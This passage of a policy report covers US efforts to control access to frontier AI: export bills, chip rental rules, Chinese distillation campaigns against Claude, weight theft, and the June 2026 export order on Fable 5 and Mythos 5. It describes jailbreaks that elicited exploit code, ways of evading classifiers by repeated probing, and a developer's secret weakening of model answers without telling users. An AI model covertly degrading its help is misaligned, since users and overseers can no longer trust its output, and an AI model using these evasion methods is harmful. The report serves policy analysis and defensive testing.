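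The two versions would affect hosted models very differently. The House bill covers access by any foreign person, over any network, to any item under US export jurisdiction whose use the Secretary of Commerce thinks could pose a serious risk. This seems broad enough to cover a chatbot and could apply to a British engineer in Texas who uses a server in Virginia. The Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), covers only access by people outside the United States, through rented computing infrastructure, to items on the Commerce Department's control list. It applies to the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based in or owned from those countries, and people under their jurisdiction. Its powers would end after ten years.

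An ordinary Claude or ChatGPT account would probably fall outside the Senate bill, because the customer uses finished software rather than renting a machine. The control list is also an obstacle to covering it, because in November 2026 BIS formally removed the entry for AI model weights that the Biden administration had added in its last days. The Senate bill would therefore do more to keep adversaries from training their own models on American chips than to keep them from using American models.

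The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meanwhile regulated rented chips without waiting for Congress. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already served such companies on that scale have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

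The requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 counts for just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits in the memory of about 20 H200s, so a data centre that rented a few dozen to a group of hackers would stay far below the threshold. The rule targets companies that train large models or run them for many users, and it doesn't stop anyone from opening an account with an American chatbot.

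### What a testing agency can add

CAISI already tests some of the models that developers keep for verified users. OpenAI gave it and Britain's AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate the model's hacking ability and safeguards. Repeating such tests at every level of access would be useful, because the identity checks for Red accounts protect very little if an ordinary account can do nearly everything a Red account can.

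With a company's permission, the agency could also test the company's screening by opening accounts that behave like an adversary's and counting how many the company catches. If it caught 57 out of 60, its true detection rate for such accounts would probably be between 86 and 99 percent. The rate for real adversaries could be lower, because they may behave in ways the testers didn't think of.

Testers should measure false accusations just as carefully, and separately for different groups. In the example with 10 million accounts, suppose 1 percent of the honest customers write in Chinese, and the software wrongly flags 10 percent of them but only 0.4 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 0.5 percent, so a company that looked only at the average would miss that its software wrongly flags customers who write in Chinese 25 times as often as other customers.

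CAISI could also help by collecting descriptions of confirmed operations, removing customers' details and sending the descriptions to all the developers. A group that OpenAI bans can open an account with Anthropic the same afternoon, and neither company sees the other's records. CAISI should not circulate unconfirmed flags, because at the error rates in the example, a shared list of flagged accounts would name almost 50,000 honest people, and one company's mistake could lock them out of every service. Technical traces, such as the address of a server that controls malware, are safer to share than names. A list of traces would still need expiry dates and a way to correct errors, because an address may belong to someone else a month later.

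CAISI's parent body, NIST, writes technical standards, and companies need a standard for screening customers. The November rule calls for "robust" investigation of customers, and a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) calls for "rigorous" checks against unauthorised remote access. The House bill would cover even "negligent" access. Without a description of adequate screening, a company can't easily tell whether it has been negligent.

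A good standard would require stricter checks as the danger rises. An ordinary chatbot might need only a country block and monitoring. A company that sends millions of requests through the programming interface might have to name its owners and say whether it resells access, and anyone who wants a hacking model with fewer refusals might have to prove their identity and use a security key. For each level, the standard could set a minimum catch rate, a maximum rate of false accusations and a time limit for reviews. It could also require companies to offer human review of rejections and to delete passport scans once they are no longer needed, since a database of security researchers' identity documents would be worth stealing. The Senate bill partly addresses this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to report within a year on how to protect the privacy of companies that apply for remote-access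 licences and keep their costs down.

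## Preventing copying through distillation and theft

A rival that gets past a developer's customer checks can save the model's answers and train its own model on them. Closing the account later won't undo that training. An intruder who copies the weights from the developer's servers can use the model without an account.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that gives the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The student can usually read and write already but is weaker than the teacher at something valuable, such as programming. The rival throws out the teacher's bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. If the teacher answers a question *x* with the tokens *y*_1 to *y*_n, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

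L = −Σ log *p*(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_1, …, *y*_(t−1))

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the tokens before it. *L* would be zero if the student were certain of every token in advance. The rival can also have the teacher write practice problems or mark the student's attempts at them, so that the student learns by trial and error.

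Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed experiments, and the rival pays only for finished answers. Buying 13 million answers would cost $260,000 at an assumed 2 cents each, or $6.5 million at 50 cents, and a frontier model costs far more than either to develop. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction for companies short of computing power is getting repeated use out of one expensive question, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 paper from that review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models.

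A student copies only part of its teacher. It learns most about the subjects the rival asked about, and it may be too small to hold everything the teacher knows. It also learns only from what the teacher wrote, which may leave out much of how the teacher reached the answer. The rival still needs chips to train and run the student. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

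Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict it unless the company gives permission. So whether a project is misconduct depends largely on the developer's contract with the user.

### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

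| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marks for other answers, politically safe rewordings |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by AI agents, use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three. It accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, but its requests were unusually well chosen. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which is good material for training a student model. In others, it asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

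Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting answers from Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. This makes copying very hard to detect in any single account. The 16 million exchanges come to roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If 20,000 accounts each sent 20 requests a day, they could collect 16 million answers in 40 days.

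Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt, shared payment methods and matching timing. But honest businesses can produce some of the same patterns. An insurer that has Claude summarise two million claims also sends nearly identical requests on one narrow subject. The insurer would probably use one account in its own name, and it has little reason to ask for detailed reasoning about every claim. If it buys access through a reseller, though, the account no longer helps distinguish it from someone copying the model.

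Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses and details attached to the requests. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen the same groups on their own services. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check much of this. The company also has an interest in the conclusion because it supports export controls on chips. It argued that the Chinese progress that seems to show the controls have failed depends in significant part on copying.

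A Chinese company can also copy an American model without fraudulent accounts by buying conversations that other people have already had with it, for instance from an app that stores them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct copying. The developer sees only real users asking real questions, and the sale happens elsewhere.

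### Washington's accusations and Beijing's answer

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in the same month that Anthropic made its accusation, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Google has also disclosed attempts to extract its models' abilities, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis of the American response.

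The White House took up the accusation in a memo on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign groups based mainly in China were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. He promised to share information with American companies, develop best practices with them and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. He also conceded that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments.

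In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA went further and named six companies. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dates the distillation campaigns from late 2024. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique but called these campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026).

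China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese officials had been less hostile in private. A US official told Reuters that when American officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting against intellectual property theft, though it made no concrete commitments.

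How much copying has helped China is still disputed. The same US official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published figures can't settle the dispute. Anthropic later attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that its figures don't measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. The sixteen million exchanges show that the companies thought the answers were worth collecting, but measuring how much the answers helped would require training the same model with and without them.

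### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject. If a request was about hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like distillation, Anthropic sent it to the weaker Opus 4.8 model and told the user. A fourth classifier looked for requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the software that trains them. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse without telling the user.

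The system card, a long safety document published with the model, originally said Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, interfering with the model's internal activity while it wrote, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic has since replaced that wording, which Willison quoted. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations made an average number of requests, about 30 percent of their requests, or more, would be affected. They were probably much heavier users than average, so the share would be smaller, but a company that builds AI models could still have received many weakened answers.

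Fable's distillation classifier was visible from the start. The hidden limits were meant to stop rivals from using Fable as an engineer, although some reports, including WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026), described them as a defence against distillation. Distillation and use by rivals are related problems, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic said it was mainly worried about foreign adversaries, who tend to ignore terms of service and replace banned accounts.

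AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had changed the classifier so that users could see when it was triggered. In the apps, a request that triggers it now goes from Fable to Opus, and the user sees a notice. The programming interface blocks such requests by default and returns a reason (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

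There was a serious argument for secrecy. Someone trying to get past a classifier can send a request, see whether it is blocked, change a few words and try again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay written the day after the release, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had built an automatic method that works this way. If the model answers a little worse instead of blocking the request, the attacker can't easily tell which attempts succeeded. Secrecy could be even more useful against distillation, because a rival that didn't notice the weakened answers would train its student model on them.

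But the rival has ways to notice that answers have been weakened. One reader of the essay expected Chinese companies to study the pattern for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted this, since a company that has never seen Fable's full-strength answers has nothing to compare them with. A large laboratory could probably detect the weakening by giving Fable research problems that the laboratory had already solved. Hidden limits may well mislead honest users for longer than the companies they target, because a graduate student with one account could not do the same.

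Honest users also can't report a mistake they can't see. Another reader was checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper when Fable, whose limits were visible by then, switched to Opus. The answers were so good that the reader would not have noticed the switch without the message. Under the original policy, the reader might have published conclusions based on deliberately weakened help. The essay adds that many AI safety researchers work close to frontier model development, and that those the author asked couldn't tell whether the limits would affect them.

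Visibility also has drawbacks, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. But a company can tell customers when it has given them a weaker model without revealing how it detects copying. This gives an attacker some feedback, but the company can limit how many attempts an account gets. Deceiving customers about this seems hard to justify unless the company is already nearly certain that an account belongs to a copier, and then it could close the account instead.

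### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, proposes five levels of security against theft, based on the strongest attacker a developer can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state services, and level 5 stops the operations those services care about most.

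By this standard, Anthropic was still vulnerable in June 2026. Its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 says that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic uses its own security scale, which doesn't match RAND's exactly, but this puts the company below level 5. Anthropic added that it didn't think such attackers were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

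China has shown its hacking ability against other targets. In April 2026 testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Andrew Lohn said the Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology (Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*). He also heard less optimism than before that anything would restrain it.

The large size of a model's file helps defenders. Suppose an American model takes up 2.8 terabytes, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. If the developer limits the data leaving its servers to one megabyte per second, copying the file over the network takes 32 days, instead of under an hour at one gigabyte per second. That gives defenders more time to spot the leak. Customers barely notice such a limit on a single machine, because they receive only small amounts of text. But the limit doesn't stop an employee who walks out with a disk, or an intruder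 with enough control to switch it off.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026) that Washington must take responsibility for the security of U.S. AI laboratories instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. This makes economic sense because a developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the rest of the country another $4 billion, and that a better-guarded data centre would cut the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points. The improvement is worth $20 million a year to the developer and $100 million to the country as a whole. If it costs $50 million a year, a developer that considers only its own losses won't pay for it, even though the country would gain.

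The government could pay for better security or require it. It could also lend companies people who know how foreign intelligence services break in, as Trump's June memorandum on securing data centres seems meant to do. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also argues for government help, particularly for models that nobody outside the company has used yet. However, strict security has drawbacks. If the government demanded security clearances, for instance, companies might lose many of the foreign researchers who build their models.

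### The bills against model extraction

Congress has concentrated on distillation. On 15 April 2026, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The copier must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of requests, coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic had described nearly all of these signs in February.

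The definition seems too broad in one respect and too narrow in two others. It seems too broad because it relies on the companies' own terms. A student in Lyon who trains a small hobby model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would appear to commit a model extraction attack. The student would also become an "entity of concern", because that phrase covers any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they live. Officials would presumably ignore such a case, but the text doesn't require them to.

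However, the definition is about querying a model, so it doesn't clearly cover an intruder who steals the weights, though other laws already prohibit hacking. It also doesn't clearly cover a company that buys other people's conversations with the model but never queries it.

The bill also targets "fraudulent account network providers", foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to people a developer excludes because of their location. It does not cover American resellers, and it exempts services that only help people in places like China reach the internet for free expression.

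The Secretary of State, working with the agencies that decide export policy, would have 180 days to identify who has carried out attacks and who has supplied the accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers. The Commerce Department would consult the affected developers, report to Congress and publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks. Developers would share information voluntarily.

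A committee of officials would vote on whether to penalise companies by adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The president could also freeze property under American control and forbid dealings with its owners, except for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and a few other purposes.

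Read literally, the bill requires an Entity List vote only on companies that officials identify after finishing the first assessment. But the vote is due 210 days after the bill becomes law, only 30 days after the deadline for that assessment. The companies that Anthropic named in February might therefore not face a vote unless officials identified them again, although the president could still freeze their property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it and may have fixed this problem.

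Just Security defends leaving the penalties to officials' discretion, because the United States can then offer to withhold them if a company proves it has stopped copying. That discretion also lets a president give up the penalties in exchange for something unrelated, such as a trade deal. Freezing a company's property would also hurt Americans. Cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could face difficult legal questions.

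The bill omits a cheaper measure, which is to assure American developers that they can legally exchange information about copiers. The developers compete with one another, so their lawyers worry that such exchanges could break antitrust law. Just Security proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that narrow exchanges are lawful, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, and that Congress then write this protection into law. Developers could then more easily detect a network that spreads its requests over several of them, without having to share their customers' conversations.

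The House committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to CongressDocket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which listed no further action by June. Its Senate counterpart, S. 5252, has support from both parties. It went to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026). Congress could also pass the House text as part of the annual defence bill.

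### Testing how well a model resists copying

H.R. 8283 doesn't mention CAISI, but it gives the Commerce Department work that suits a testing agency. For example, it calls for a study of the strengths and weaknesses of different ways to detect copying, and CAISI could run the experiments.

With a developer's permission, testers could play the part of the copier. They would collect a fixed number of answers from the American model, train a student on them and measure how far the student catches up. If the student scores *S*_0 before training and *S*_1 afterwards, and the teacher scores *T*, the student has closed

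R = (*S*_1 − *S*_0) / (*T* − *S*_0)

of the gap. Suppose the student goes from 30 to 50 points and the teacher scores 80. It has closed 40 percent of the gap, which sounds alarming. The testers should then train an identical student on the same number of answers from the best open-weight model. If that student reaches 46, the American answers added only 4 points, or 8 percent of the gap, and a rival would lose little by using the free model. The tests should include long tasks and private questions as well as familiar benchmarks.

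This experiment would also provide some of the evidence missing from the dispute over how much copying has helped China. It could show whether 150,000 well-chosen exchanges are enough to make a noticeable difference, though not what DeepSeek or MiniMax gained, because nobody outside those companies knows exactly how they used the answers.

Testers could then repeat the collection with the developer's defences switched on, spreading the requests over 10 accounts, then 100, then 1,000. They would measure how many answers they collect before the developer stops them. If the developer stops them after 5,000 answers on 10 accounts but never notices the collection when it is spread over 1,000, it needs to get better at linking accounts, and stricter limits on each account would mostly inconvenience customers. The developer should also run its detector on ordinary traffic to count false alarms.

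CAISI could also check for hidden limits. It could give the same research tasks to the version that customers use and to a version without safeguards, and see whether the customer version does worse with no notice to the user. If the government lets CAISI publish the results, researchers could rely on a model without taking the developer's word.

The agency also has to protect the models it tests. It receives unreleased models with few or no safeguards, which are what a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal. Testing them on the developer's servers avoids creating a second copy of the weights that could be stolen. If the agency needs its own copy for classified work, the government's machines have to be at least as secure as the developer's, or the model will be easier to steal from the government than from the developer.

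## Using export controls and staged release

Customer checks and defences against copying are meant to keep particular people from using a model while it stays on the market. In June 2026 the government twice restricted whole models instead. It put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls three days after their release, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group at first.

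### What export law covers

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The act lets BIS regulate exports of items under US jurisdiction and their later movement between or within foreign countries. BIS can change these rules without asking for public comment first, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

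The items include goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A company exports a chip design when it emails the design to an engineer in Munich. If the engineer then sends it to Shanghai, that is a reexport. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in Boston is a deemed export, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

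Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, companies apply for licences to export them, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the applications. But BIS can also write privately to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for an item, even one that isn't on the list. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are fast because they skip the steps at which somebody else could object. The government doesn't publish them, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the other three departments don't have to approve them, S&P Global reports.

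### Whether using a hosted model exports anything

When someone in Paris asks Claude a question, the question goes to a server and an answer comes back. To call this an export, the government has to say whether the export is the model's weights, the answer, or access to the running model.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that model weights are the easiest case for export controls because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers who repair its safeguards, rather than its customers.

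A model's answer can count as technology under export controls if it contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. If a model writes a working attack for a user in Tehran, the developer has arguably exported it, but this argument doesn't cover harmless answers, such as a wedding speech. To use this argument to block every answer, the government has to show that the developer's safeguards can't reliably separate attacks from harmless answers.

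Treating access as an export would cover the most people, but it has the weakest support in the existing rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, under BIS's 2016 explanation, a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and potential access isn't one either. Someone chatting with Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. The government could reply that users can still extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

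The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which also suggests that existing law doesn't cover remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove a doubt. The regulations also exempt software that has already circulated widely, which might have helped Anthropic. Overall, the government has a strong case for controlling the weights and an arguable one for controlling dangerous answers. Its case for controlling ordinary use by foreigners inside the United States looks weak.

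### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government had tried to control models once before, through a published rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The part on weights applied only to closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, that took at least 10^26 calculations to train.

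Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it never enforced. The text stayed in the regulations, as Miller & Chevalier pointed out in 2026, until BIS formally removed it that November. The entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, but the department relied on other provisions. The entry would have been little use, since Anthropic wasn't sending its weights to anybody.

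### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. The company therefore gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers passed requests about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8.

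The public could therefore reach Mythos's hacking abilities if somebody found a good enough way around the classifiers. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

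Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak. It got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the risk of jailbreaks with officials including Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026). Officials then had a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The administration says that it asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused.

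Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

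He cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The Commerce Department had never used it against a commercially available AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. He also cited a regulation about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order went much further than that regulation's purpose, since even a nurse in Manchester couldn't use Fable without a licence. But the regulations don't count a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, so a Beijing company's Delaware subsidiary would apparently have qualified as American, although its foreign employees would not.

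Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. If two million of Fable's users in the United States were foreign nationals, a check that caught 99 percent of them would still have let 20,000 through, and each might have counted as a violation.

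Applying for licences was no more practical. BIS estimates that its application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, so filling one out for each of a million foreign users would have taken nearly 500,000 hours. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours but left its other models running, since the order didn't mention them.

### What officials feared

Over the following days, administration officials and allies gave explanations that didn't quite match. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that the concern was the jailbreak and that the restriction could end once Anthropic had patched it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Semafor's source said the White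 House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Each fear needs a different remedy. A patch can fix a jailbreak, but it won't strengthen the government's networks or remove a partner with Chinese connections. Since the letter included no reason for the restriction, Anthropic couldn't tell from it what would get the restriction lifted.

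Four members of Congress from both parties raised this problem with Lutnick on 18 June in a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026)). They asked which tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what criteria the department would use to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the testing agency bill, H.R. 9363, the same day.

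Anthropic thought the danger was small. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could produce Amazon's exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Fortune (2026) reported on an open letter in which security experts similarly said that AI had been finding bugs and writing exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year.

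If these tests are right, Amazon's discovery gave attackers nothing they couldn't also get from a Chinese model, and restricting Fable on that ground alone made no sense. Tech Policy Press describes this as a choice between controlling only new capabilities and controlling any sensitive capability, even one already widely available. The broader approach would cover nearly every frontier model.

But officials also had to consider what the next jailbreak might do. Uren explains that Fable's public release was safe only if its safeguards held, because a universal jailbreak would have given every user the abilities of Mythos. Amazon's small breach might have been the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic's comparison with other models covers only what Amazon had already found, so it doesn't address this risk. The thousands of hours of failed attacks are some reassurance, though Anthropic itself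 expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### What the government's testers did

Kessler defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called. He said BIS had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which does such assessments for the department. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no particular test.

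The only CAISI finding on record comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI tested the original ones, so Lutnick may have acted against the model on 12 June either after his own testers had praised its safeguards or before he had their results. He could have been right in either case, because even strong safeguards may not be enough for a model like this. But officials had reportedly told CAISI that same week to pause its public reports, so outsiders couldn't check.

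### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also sometimes flags ordinary debugging as hacking, so Fable interrupts more harmless programming work.

On 26 June Lutnick removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. Semafor reported that there were more than 100, all American. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. The more dangerous model therefore came back first, while Fable remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos was easier because it had few users and the government knew who they were. Listing organisations also meant that nobody had to sort people by nationality. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any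 time", according to Axios.

He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The commitments therefore covered future models, although the dispute was about one jailbreak in one product. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests.

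Fable was available again worldwide from 1 July. Mythos was no longer under export controls, but its release was still staged. A set of American organisations regained access, and Anthropic kept working with the government on when its other partners, in the US and abroad, could have it.

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four questions:

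- How much can the attacker do that other available tools don't already allow?
- For how many kinds of attack does the trick work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the trick into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the question about other tools. It might score higher on effort, since Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A scale like this could have given both sides something specific to argue about on 11 June. But the companies writing the scale also sell the models, so it would be better for a testing agency to do the scoring.

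No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once the models came back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The Commerce Department could therefore send the same kind of letter again with no precedent for or against it.

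### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the models could do. It had intended to make them available to everyone, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE, OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

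On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The limited preview had lasted 12 days.

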